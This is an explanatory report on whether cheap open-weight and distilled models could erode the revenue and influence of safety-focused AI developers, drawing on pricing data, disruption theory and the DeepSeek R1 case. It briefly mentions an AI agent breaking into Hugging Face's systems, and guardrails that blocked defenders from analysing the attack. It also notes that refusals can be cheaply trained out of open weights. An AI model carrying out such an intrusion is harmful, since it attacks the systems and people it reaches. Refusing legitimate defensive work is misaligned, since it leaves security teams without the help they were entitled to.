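# Can cheaper open or distilled models undercut safety-focused AI developers?

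## The argument and what would have to be true

A few American companies build the most capable large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and charge customers to use them. Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have long warned that the technology could cause serious harm, and both spend money on testing their models and blocking misuse. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, developers in China and elsewhere have released a series of low-cost models, many of which anyone can download.

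The worry is that cheap models become good enough for most work, customers leave, and the developers that pay for safety lose money, influence or the will to keep paying. It applies to AI the business scholar Clayton Christensen's theory of low-end disruption, in which a cheaper, worse product improves until it displaces the established one. The commercial half of the worry is already common in the business press. Most corporate work does not need the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, and one investor quoted there expects open models to handle 95% of business queries eventually, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic the other 5%. The full argument has five links:

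1. Cheap models reach the ability that most buyers need.
2. Buyers move their work to those models.
3. The safety-focused developers lose revenue or profit margin, and not only their share of a growing market.
4. That loss reduces their safety work, or their influence on the rules and norms that other developers follow.
5. The models that replace theirs are less safe.

Any of these conditions can fail even if the ones before it hold. On ability, for example, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the best downloadable models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and *What comes next with open models*, from the language-model newsletter Interconnects, puts them 6 to 18 months behind. If buyers' needs stay the same, either lag is short enough for cheap models to take the leaders' business, because a cheap model can now do a job that only the best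 model could do last year. The threat is much smaller if buyers keep finding harder jobs. The Interconnects article predicts that the gap will widen as the leading models move into long, specialized work in fields such as law and health care, where the training material is not on the public web.

How easily buyers can switch models also varies. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes how a buyer on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models, can switch by changing one string of text. But people get used to the tools around a model. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, observes that programmers tend to stay with the coding agent they started with, whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

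### Weights, tokens and prices

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for a model whose weights anyone can download, modify and train further. It avoids "open source" because many developers release the weights but withhold the training data or code. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed cloud service. Businesses usually do so through an API, which takes requests from their software and meters their use.

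Metered prices are based on tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. Developers quote separate prices per million tokens for input, which the customer sends, and output, which the model writes. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that output typically costs four to eight times as much as input. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 87 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to figures in *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026).

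List prices can mislead, though, because buyers care about the cost of a finished task, which depends on both the token price and the number of tokens the model uses, including the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, twice Kimi K3's price, so Kimi's advantage on output disappears if it uses twice as many tokens. Stratechery cites reports that Kimi does use significantly more. Downloading a free model saves the cost of the research, but someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run it.

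Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing or assisting serious harm: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and restricting who gets access. The developer of a closed model can use all of these because it controls the machines the model runs on. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps only the safeguards built in through training. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to add filters and monitoring, and Özcan and colleagues warn that further training can remove the refusals at little cost, sometimes by accident.

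### Three kinds of cheap model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains part of the teacher's ability at a much lower cost than developing that ability from scratch.

People discussing cheap AI often group together open-weight models, models distilled from another company's, and the small models that frontier developers distil from their own larger ones. (A frontier developer is one whose best model is among the most capable available at the time.) These categories overlap, since a company can distil a rival's model and then publish the weights, but they affect the argument differently.

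Open weights matter mainly because any company with the hardware can host the model, so the original developer cannot keep the price far above the cost of running it or supervise the users.

Distillation lets a competitor cheaply get some of the abilities a frontier developer paid to develop. The market research firm IDC (2026) notes that the resulting model also operates outside the original provider's access controls and safety systems. Commentators disagree about how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that distillation cannot give China equal or superior AI but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier. According to Stratechery, distillation is a big advantage but does not account for all of the Chinese companies' success.

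When customers switch to a frontier developer's own cheaper models, the problem is commercial and hardly one of safety. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and that Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. A customer who moves from Fable to Opus may reduce Anthropic's margin, but the work stays under Anthropic's safeguards. Lower prices may not keep every customer, though. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash came within one point of Luna on an independent index of model ability and cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI's cut.

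### Which developers count as safety-focused

In this report, a safety-focused developer is a frontier developer that spends money on and publicly commits to testing, safeguards and alignment research, which is work on making models reliably do what people intend. Developers differ in how much they do this. The most systematic comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

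The label "safety-focused" fits the top three companies best, though people dispute even that. A C+ is a mediocre grade, and none of the nine companies scored above D+ on plans for existential safety, meaning control of AI that could threaten humanity. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models neared danger thresholds. If the leaders' safety work is this weak, the world loses less when a cheaper company takes their customers.

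The five companies that answered the institute's survey also received the five highest scores, so a low grade may partly reflect a company's failure to respond. Z.ai, which releases open weights, finished above xAI, and Mistral, a French company, scored lowest, so the ranking does not divide neatly into safe closed American models and unsafe open Chinese ones. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, was not among the nine companies graded.

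Critics' more pointed objection is that safety talk is good for business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain from scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, meaning rules that entrench the largest companies in the name of safety. Amodei replied in the Anthropic statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though he conceded that barring US businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition. A company can profit from warnings it sincerely believes, so the motive does not settle whether the warnings are right.

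### Tokens, spending, profit and influence

"Undercut" can mean that a developer loses share of tokens, share of spending, profit, or influence. Each of these losses can happen without the others.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyzes OpenRouter records in which open-weight models have a much larger share of tokens than of revenue. In the week of April 13, 2026, they handled 48.4% of the tokens and took in 15.3% of the dollars, so the average token from a closed model earned about five times as much. In the first week of 2024, open-weight models had 84.4% of tokens and 48.1% of dollars, so closed models gained share on both measures even as the cheap models improved a lot. *State of AI* (2026), also based on OpenRouter data, suggests that closed models get the high-value tasks and open models get large volumes of lower-value ones.

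That is decent evidence against a collapse before mid-2026, but it has some large gaps. OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's token use, its customers are disproportionately developers, and the figures stop before Kimi K3 came out. Shares also don't show how much the market is growing, and in a fast-growing market a model's revenue can rise while its share collapses. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter went from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

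A developer's profit can fall even if it keeps all its customers. Liu (2026) reported in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Anthropic had abandoned a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model and that OpenAI was cutting prices on two of its smaller models. In an example from Stratechery, three suppliers can each make ten units of the same good, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The price is then $20, and the lowest-cost supplier earns $10 on each unit. If a fourth supplier enters that can make ten units at $12 each, the $20 supplier drops out and the price settles between $15 and just under $20. The lowest-cost supplier still sells ten units, but its profit can fall by as much as half.

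According to Stratechery, Anthropic and OpenAI are probably among the low-cost suppliers, a shortage of computing capacity keeps their prices high, and they can make up for lower prices with volume. If so, cheap competitors would reduce their profits without driving them out of business. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a company that sells little besides the model would be hurt most, because its margins could erode before it builds advantages in distribution, data or customer relationships. A developer that expands beyond the model to deliver whole services may capture more of what customers spend but keep less of it as cash, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026).

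An AI developer's influence depends only loosely on its revenue. Anthropic was a far smaller business in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments tying safety measures to what its models could do. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have contributed to laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Influence can also shift toward a company that earns little. Releasing weights lets a developer spread its model widely even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes of Moonshot.

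### Weaker safety work and less safe replacements

Competition could reduce safety work in two ways. A company with less money may cut its safety budget, or it may decide that caution is pointless while rivals press ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described the second. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in a passage that PC Gamer quoted. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included a public announcement and an assessment that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

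Both statements concern what rivals build and release, and neither depends on lost sales. A competitor with weak safeguards could therefore lead a safety-focused developer to lower its standards without taking any of its revenue. Losing revenue to a careful competitor, even a great deal of it, would not give the developer this reason to relax.

Another argument is that the market rewards safety. Businesses that build on a model suffer when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of this supply chain, that competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's investment in safety. This is plausible for errors and embarrassments that harm the provider's customers. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, whose victims are mostly not customers, and it leaves competition from open-weight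 providers, the situation at issue here, largely to future work.

Amodei argues in the Anthropic statement that open-weight models may carry more risk because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them after release. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes how much this matters, arguing that determined attackers already get around the protections on closed models, while open weights let outsiders check safety claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Stratechery discusses an incident in which an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The guardrails on American models blocked its security team from analyzing the attack, so the team used GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that the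 added risk from open weights is still unclear, and that private companies have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models.

If the replacements are less safe, they can do harm even if safety-focused developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their revenue and their safety work, because people can still download the weights. Someone planning a cyberattack needs a capable model with removable safeguards, regardless of how many companies have switched to it. Amodei similarly says that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

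## Steel, disk drives and Linux: the record of disruption theory

The first three links of the argument are that a cheap product becomes good enough, buyers move to it, and the established sellers lose money. Business scholars have argued about this pattern for thirty years. Its best-known explanation comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School. The idea first reached general readers in *Disruptive Technologies: Catching the Wave*, a 1995 Harvard Business Review article. Christensen was the article's second author, behind his colleague Joseph Bower, as Raynor points out in *Of waves and ripples*. Christensen's 1997 book, *The Innovator's Dilemma*, made the theory famous.

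The record of disruption theory doesn't support treating it as a law, as people who expect cheap AI to ruin the leading developers sometimes do. Two researchers asked outside experts about 77 cases that Christensen and a coauthor had put forward as examples, and only seven fit the theory in full. Still, the pattern does occur, and the industries where it did and didn't appear give some idea of what to look for in AI.

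### Why incumbents give up the low end

Established companies, or incumbents, improve their products every year, mostly for their most demanding and highest-paying customers. Christensen called these improvements sustaining innovations, whether small steps or major breakthroughs, because they make a good product better for existing customers. This becomes a problem for incumbents when products improve faster than customers' needs grow. In 1983 a typist could type faster than a personal computer could process the text, and sometimes had to wait for it to catch up. Later processors were far faster than typing required. Christensen called this overshoot, and it leaves some customers who would gladly accept a worse product for less money.

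An entrant sells a cheap product that most of the incumbent's customers consider inferior and won't switch to for the price alone. The customers who do switch are the incumbent's least profitable. The incumbent lets them go because the money it would spend keeping them earns more when it goes into better products for more profitable customers.

*What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) explains why entrants move upmarket after incumbents retreat, using what it calls a price umbrella. Usually several entrants with similar costs arrive at about the same time. As long as a high-cost incumbent still sells at the low end, its costs keep the price up and all the entrants earn good profits. Once the incumbent leaves, the entrants compete only with each other and the price falls. To restore their profits, they improve the product and move up to the next tier, where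 they can undercut another high-cost incumbent. The process repeats until mainstream customers find the cheap product good enough and switch in large numbers.

Each retreat upmarket looks sensible to the manager who makes it. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) draw on mathematical models by the strategy scholars Ron Adner and Peter Zemsky, in which the pursuit of profit leads both incumbents and entrants upmarket and gives neither a reason to move down. Interviews with managers in the disk-drive industry revealed an organizational cause as well. Projects with high margins and known customers got funded, even when senior managers had explicitly asked for something else.

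This definition excludes much of what people call disruption. An entrant that offers the incumbents' best customers an equal or better product is making a sustaining attack, and the theory predicts that the incumbents will fight back and usually win. Only 6% of the entrants that tried this in Christensen's disk-drive study succeeded. By this definition, Uber did not disrupt the taxi business, because it offered a better service to people who already took taxis. In AI, a cheap model that handles simple jobs is therefore a different kind of threat from a near-frontier model sold at a moderate discount, as Kimi K3 was.

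An entrant can also start with people who previously bought nothing. Christensen and colleagues call this a new-market foothold and give the personal copier as an example. Xerox sold expensive machines to large corporations, while school librarians made do with carbon paper until cheaper copiers arrived in the late 1970s. Incumbents can overlook such entrants even more easily, because the entrants don't take customers from them at first.

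### Steel mills and reinforcing bar

Steel is the standard example of low-end disruption. Integrated mills make steel from iron ore in very large plants. Minimills melt scrap in electric arc furnaces, a process that spread from the mid-1960s and cut costs by 20%, according to Missouri S&T's *Disruptive Innovation Theory*. At first, minimills could make only the lowest-quality steel, such as rebar, the rods used to reinforce concrete.

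Integrated mills earned little on rebar and gave it up, which was easier because they measured success by profit margin. Suppose a mill sells $900 million of sheet steel at a 20% margin and $100 million of rebar at 7%. Its overall margin is 18.7%. If it stops making rebar, its margin rises to 20% and its managers look better, although the company earns $7 million less. Christensen and colleagues suggested in 2018 that mills judging themselves by profit per ton might have tried to keep rebar, whose large volume helped to spread overhead costs.

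In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Christensen and Michael Raynor reported that the price of rebar fell by about 20% after the last integrated mill left that market in 1979. Minimills had made money because their higher-cost rivals kept the price up. With those rivals gone, they needed a better product than rebar, and they moved on to structural steel.

Sheet steel, the most profitable product, looked safe from minimills because they couldn't afford the equipment to make it well. According to Shortform's *History of Steel Innovation Shows Market Disruption*, continuous thin-slab casting changed this in 1987 by making sheet much cheaper to produce. But the quality was still too low for makers of cars, cans and appliances, so the minimills again started with less demanding buyers.

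The minimills needed a new technology to move from rebar into sheet steel, because their cost advantage in rebar was not enough. The technology let them make a better product without taking on the integrated mills' costs. Christensen and colleagues call this an extendable core, and some industries have never had one. Cheap hotels have historically struggled to approach the level of the Four Seasons because better service requires more staff and better buildings, which would erase their cost advantage.

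The climb can also take decades. Nucor, the best-known minimill company, needed more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest integrated steelmakers. In computers, where the technology improved much faster, Compaq caught up with the minicomputer maker DEC in 12 years. AI models improve faster than either, so Nucor's slow rise gives little reason to expect cheaper models to take as long.

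The integrated mills also had problems unrelated to cheap rebar. While trade barriers protected them from foreign steel, their managers had agreed to labor contracts with expensive pensions and health care. When the barriers fell, a shrinking workforce had to support a growing number of retirees. Asked whether he could have saved Bethlehem Steel, Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, answered, "I don't think Christ could have done it." A new company with no retirees would have had an advantage whatever kind of furnace it used. So even in the theory's leading example, it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from the retreat upmarket and how much from pension and health care obligations.

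### Disk drives and the fear of cannibalization

Christensen (1997) wrote in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that he studied disk drives because a friend had told him geneticists study fruit flies for their short generations, and the disk-drive industry had similarly short ones. Fourteen-inch drives gave way to 8-inch drives, then to 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch ones, as new companies rose and fell.

Christensen found that incumbents usually led when an innovation improved what their customers already cared about, such as capacity or recording density, while entrants led when it offered something else. Smaller disk drives held too little data for the incumbents' main customers, but they suited makers of smaller computers, who wanted small, light drives. Their capacity then grew until the incumbents' customers could use them too.

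Managers could have been slow to adopt small drives for several reasons, which are hard to separate using case histories. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) used data on disk-drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate the effects of three factors: cannibalization, in which an incumbent's new product takes sales from its old one; preemption, the wish to enter a market before rivals do; and any difference in cost between incumbents and entrants.

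A made-up example shows how the first two work against each other. An incumbent earns $10 on each old drive and would earn $4 on each new one. An entrant gains $4 from every new drive it sells, but the incumbent loses $6 whenever one of its customers switches from its old drive to its new one, so it would rather wait. But if an entrant is about to take those customers, the incumbent will lose the $10 either way and should launch the new drive immediately. A company's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

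Igami built this into a model in which manufacturers look ahead and choose when to adopt the new drives. He found that incumbents had a substantial cost advantage over entrants and strong reasons to adopt first, but held back because of cannibalization. In Igami's 2013 draft, cannibalization explained at least 51% of the gap in adoption timing between incumbents and entrants, and the published figure is 57%.

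This partly supports the theory. The incumbents did hesitate, and incompetence wasn't the main cause. But it suggests that the delay was less a matter of blindness than *The Innovator's Dilemma* implies, and more a calculation that can change when rivals become more threatening. If OpenAI believes that customers will leave for a cheap Chinese model anyway, the fear of losing sales of its expensive models is no longer a good reason to withhold a cheap one.

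Incumbents have also found ways around the problem. Christensen's usual advice is to set up a separate unit that can pursue the cheap product without meeting the parent company's profit targets. Christensen and colleagues cite a study of newspapers' responses to digital media, in which one paper launched its online business as a separate venture from the start and kept its market leadership.

### Seven cases out of 77

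Most of the evidence so far comes from cases that Christensen chose. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh re-examined all 77 of his examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They asked one or more experts on each case about its history and didn't mention disruption until the end of the conversation.

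The questions covered four conditions. Incumbents had to be improving their products before the disruptive one appeared. The improvement had to exceed what most customers could use. Incumbents had to be able to make a simpler, cheaper and still profitable product, with no legal barrier to doing so. The leading companies had to flounder because of the new product, which the researchers explained could mean losing significant market share.

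| Condition | Cases that met it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| The improvement overshot customers' needs | 17 of 77 (22%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 of 77 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 of 77 (62%) |
| All four | 7 of 77 (9%) |

When two experts on the same case disagreed about whether it met a condition, the researchers counted the condition as met, which favored the theory. The seven cases that passed included Salesforce, Amazon and Intuit's QuickBooks.

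The theory did worst on overshoot, which is probably the condition that matters most for AI. King and Baatartogtokh had expected overshoot to be common in computing, where processors improved quickly, but their experts told them it was infrequent even there. Local area networks, which connect the computers in an office, kept getting faster, but customers kept finding uses for the extra speed. A medical expert questioned what overshoot would mean in surgery ("too little risk of death?") when asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived.

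The 9% is a rough figure because it depends on experts' yes-or-no answers about what most customers could absorb, sometimes decades earlier, and other experts might answer differently. Ezra Zuckerman, a sociologist who responded to the study, argued that overshoot isn't central to the theory. Dropping that condition would raise the share of cases that fit, but no more than 47 could meet the other three conditions together, and the true number may be much lower.

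But without overshoot, the theory loses much of its predictive power, because overshoot is the reason to expect low-end products to threaten incumbents. What remains is closer to the ordinary observation that a cheaper product sometimes beats a more expensive one.

The study also found other explanations for many of the cases. In at least 40% of the cases, changed conditions made large scale more valuable, so the market had room for only a few companies, old or new. Railroads, for example, let a few big meatpacking plants supply the whole country in place of local butchers. In at least 30%, a new opportunity attracted so many entrants that, although most failed, one was likely to find the best business model before the incumbents did. New entrants could beat incumbents this way in AI too, whether or not anyone's models overshoot what customers need.

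### Lepore's critique and the record of forecasts

The historian Jill Lepore made the best-known attack on the theory in *The Disruption Machine*, a 2014 New Yorker essay. She objected to its reliance on selected cases and pointed out that some of the supposed victims still dominated their industries. Seagate was still making disk drives, U.S. Steel was still making steel, and Bucyrus, which Christensen had described as losing out to makers of hydraulic excavators, was still a leader in its business.

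Christensen responded that month in an interview with the editor of the Harvard Business Review, complaining that people had twisted the word disruption to justify whatever they already wanted to do. The 2015 restatement added that critics sometimes attack shortcomings that later research has addressed. Christensen and colleagues discuss the survivors in their response to a different critic, where they say the test of disruption is whether a company loses its leadership of the industry, not whether it ceases to exist. Seagate meets that test because it overlooked 3.5-inch drives and temporarily lost the lead.

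That definition is reasonable, but it is milder than Christensen and Raynor's 2003 claim that disruptors are on a path that "will ultimately crush the incumbents". Lepore was right to hold them to that claim. Even the milder version is serious for a safety-focused AI developer, which could lose its lead, and with it some of its profit and influence, while remaining a large company for decades.

Predictions are a better test of a theory. Christensen made several public forecasts, and some were clearly wrong. In the 1995 article, he and Bower warned that disk-drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as they had ignored earlier small formats. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against." Marks was right, and by 2015 the industry had stopped making 1.8-inch drives,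 while 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound remained a specialized tool.

Christensen's most famous wrong prediction, made in June 2007, was that the iPhone would not succeed. The prediction followed from his theory. Apple was making a sustaining attack, offering a better phone to the customers that existing phone makers most wanted, so those companies should have defended themselves vigorously. In the 2015 restatement of the theory, Christensen and his coauthors still classify the iPhone's early success as sustaining, but say that Apple later disrupted the laptop as people's main way of getting online.

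This may be true. The same innovation can be disruptive to one business and sustaining to another, as the internet was disruptive to department stores and sustaining to catalogue retailers. But an analyst who can decide afterwards which business was disrupted will rarely be wrong. King and Baatartogtokh suggest a simpler explanation, that the prediction failed because people's idea of what they needed from a phone expanded very quickly.

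Disruption theory has also had successes. Christensen and colleagues report that forecasts published in 2004 were right for four of six industries. Raynor used the theory to predict which of 48 ventures inside Intel had survived, without knowing the outcomes, and did significantly better than chance. Business students then tried the same task with six of the ventures each. They did no better than the base rate at first, but after a short lesson in the theory their ability to predict success improved by 50%. These tests were small, and a venture's survival is weak evidence that it displaced an industry's leader. The results suggest that the theory contains useful information, but they don't show that cheap entrants usually win.

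The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tried to measure how often potentially disruptive technologies displace established companies, and found that they rarely do. Incumbents introduced such technologies as often as entrants did. The new technologies were not generally cheaper than the old, but disruption was more likely when they were. This matters for AI because many of the entrants are much cheaper. In earlier work, Sood and Tellis had also found that competing technologies usually overtake each other more than once, so a cheap entrant that catches up may fall behind again.

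### Linux, Sun and Microsoft

Free software is a closer precedent for open-weight models than steel or disk drives, which had to be manufactured and shipped. Once free software is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The most important example is Linux, an operating system (the software that runs a computer's other programs). The Finnish student Linus Torvalds began it in 1991, and anyone may use, change and redistribute it.

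Companies that sold Unix, an older family of operating systems, suffered most from Linux. Sun Microsystems, one of the largest, sold powerful servers built around its own processors and its own version of Unix, Solaris. Linux worked so much like Unix that customers could often move their programs with modest effort, and it ran on ordinary servers with cheap Intel chips. Early users put it on web servers and other jobs that didn't need a Sun machine. As the Intel chips and Linux itself improved, Linux took over more demanding work.

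Sun's decline is about the closest parallel in the software industry to the rebar story. Its annual revenue fell from about $18 billion in fiscal 2001 to about $11 billion two years later. Linux was not the only cause, since much of the drop came from the collapse of dot-com companies that had bought Sun's servers, but revenue didn't recover with the economy. Sun began selling cheaper Intel-compatible servers and eventually published the Solaris code, and Oracle bought the company in 2010.

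Microsoft, by contrast, kept the desktop, and its server business went on growing alongside Linux. Linux was just as free on the desktop, but Windows came with the machine, and the programs people used at work and at home were written for it. A company that dropped Windows would have had to replace those programs and retrain its staff, so the price of the operating system was a small part of the cost of switching.

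The free Linux operating system helped to bring down Sun but left Microsoft mostly unharmed. The main reason seems to be the difference in switching costs, since Sun's customers could take their software with them and Microsoft's couldn't.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga, gives four reasons why closed software as a whole survived. One is that open and closed software suited different customers. Companies with their own engineers wanted code they could inspect and change, or wanted to avoid paying for every user. Many others wanted a finished system and somebody to call when it broke. Closed-source companies also stopped depending on licenses alone and sold infrastructure, security, consulting and support around the software. Economists call these complementary assets.

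Demand grew as well. Free web servers made it cheaper to put a business online, and those businesses then bought databases and cloud computing. This growth more than made up for the value lost in the part of the market that became free. Many companies also adopted the free product themselves. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud service. Amazon built a cloud business partly on open software it didn't own, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free rival to its own database.

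Taboga concludes that free software moved profits around the industry more than it destroyed them. That seems right for the industry as a whole, but profits earned by other companies didn't help Sun. He acknowledges that companies whose main product became a commodity were hurt by the change. The worry is about particular companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it matters a great deal whether they are in Sun's position or Microsoft's.

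### Where open weights differ from Linux

The largest difference between Linux and open-weight models is who pays for improvement. Taboga notes that open weights come from expensive corporate training runs and are published for strategic reasons, rather than being a volunteer commons. The contrast is not absolute, since companies such as IBM and Intel have long paid engineers to work on Linux. But thousands of people can improve Linux a little at a time, and if one sponsor leaves, the others carry on from the same code. A better AI model usually needs someone to fund another large training run.

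If Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, customers could keep the models they had already downloaded and adapt them to particular jobs, but they couldn't cheaply turn them into next year's frontier model. That limit protects the leading developers only if buyers keep finding harder work for AI.

Distillation can lower costs, but the cheaper model depends on a stronger "teacher" model. Minimills had a mild version of this problem, since much of the scrap they melted was steel that integrated mills had once made, but they could draw on many decades of it. A distilled model needs a recent teacher to keep up, so if it drove the teacher's developer out of business, its own progress would slow too.

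Open weights also cost more to run than Linux, so a buyer's savings depend on how much of the closed developer's price was profit and research. And users can't read and repair weights the way programmers can with source code.

All of this makes open weights a weaker competitor than Linux was. But changing models can be far easier than moving a Windows program to Linux, which helps open weights. When a customer buys only the model's output through an API, the seller's position looks more like Sun's than Microsoft's.

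### Conditions to check against AI

For cheap models to disrupt the leading developers in Christensen's sense, most of the following conditions should hold. The fifth comes mainly from the experience with Linux.

1. Many buyers get more ability from the leaders' models than they can use. If so, they should stay with older or smaller models when better ones come out. If they upgrade each time and find harder work for the new model, their needs are still growing.
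2. The cheap models start in work that the leaders hardly want, because the margins are thin or the customers previously used no AI at all.
3. The leaders give up that work. A leader that cuts prices or sells a good cheap model of its own is fighting for it, although the fight may still cost it profit.
4. The entrants can move up without taking on the leaders' costs. The things to watch are whether the cost per task stays low as the models improve, and who pays for the next training run.
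5. Customers can leave easily, and the products, contracts and services around the leaders' models don't hold them.
6. The leaders' revenue or profit falls. Losing share isn't enough, because markets that go through disruption tend to grow.

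## DeepSeek R1 and the falling price of a given ability

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1-preview, which cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. R1 cost $0.55 and $2.19, about one twenty-seventh as much. It was also cheaper than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model and cost $3 and $15 at the time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

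DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The company also allowed users to train other models on R1's outputs, and published six small models distilled from R1.

R1 came close to the full version of o1 on many tests. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% on a set of real software repairs, against 48.9%. OpenAI's model did better on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and much better on obscure facts (47.0% to 30.1%). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, counted 11 benchmarks with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. It expected o1 to be somewhat better in practice than the scores suggested, because developers tend to publish results that favor their own models. But the gap is small and o1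 cost 27 times as much, so a buyer with math or coding problems could reasonably ignore it.

### Why open weights hold the price down

A company that sells a closed model cheaply can raise the price once customers depend on it. DeepSeek couldn't do this with R1, because other companies could host the same model.

Suppose a hosting company rents a group of chips for $30 an hour, and they generate 20 million tokens an hour. Each million tokens costs the company $1.50. If everyone else charges $60, it can charge $10 and still make a large profit, but then another host can download the same weights and charge $5. The price keeps falling until it is not much more than $1.50. R1's actual price fits this pattern. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek: R1* page (2025) lists the model at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, slightly above DeepSeek's own launch price.

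R1 is also fairly cheap to run for its size because it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 specialized sub-networks, and each token passes through eight of them plus one that every token uses.

That efficiency probably doesn't explain the price gap with o1, though. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost, but it couldn't rule out that R1 was also more efficient. If Epoch is right, OpenAI could have cut o1's price a lot without losing money on each token, so R1 threatened OpenAI's profits more than its ability to stay in the market.

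Open weights cap only the price of the open model. OpenAI could keep charging $60 for o1 to customers who didn't consider R1 a substitute, because they needed better factual recall or didn't want to use a Chinese model. How much R1 lowered o1's price therefore depended on how many customers were willing to switch.

### What the $6 million paid for

R1 became famous for its training cost as well as its price. DeepSeek built it in two main stages. It first trained a base model, V3, to predict text. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and a later version of the R1 paper adds $294,000 for turning V3 into R1. Both figures are based on an assumed price of $2 per hour for each Nvidia H800 chip.

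| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
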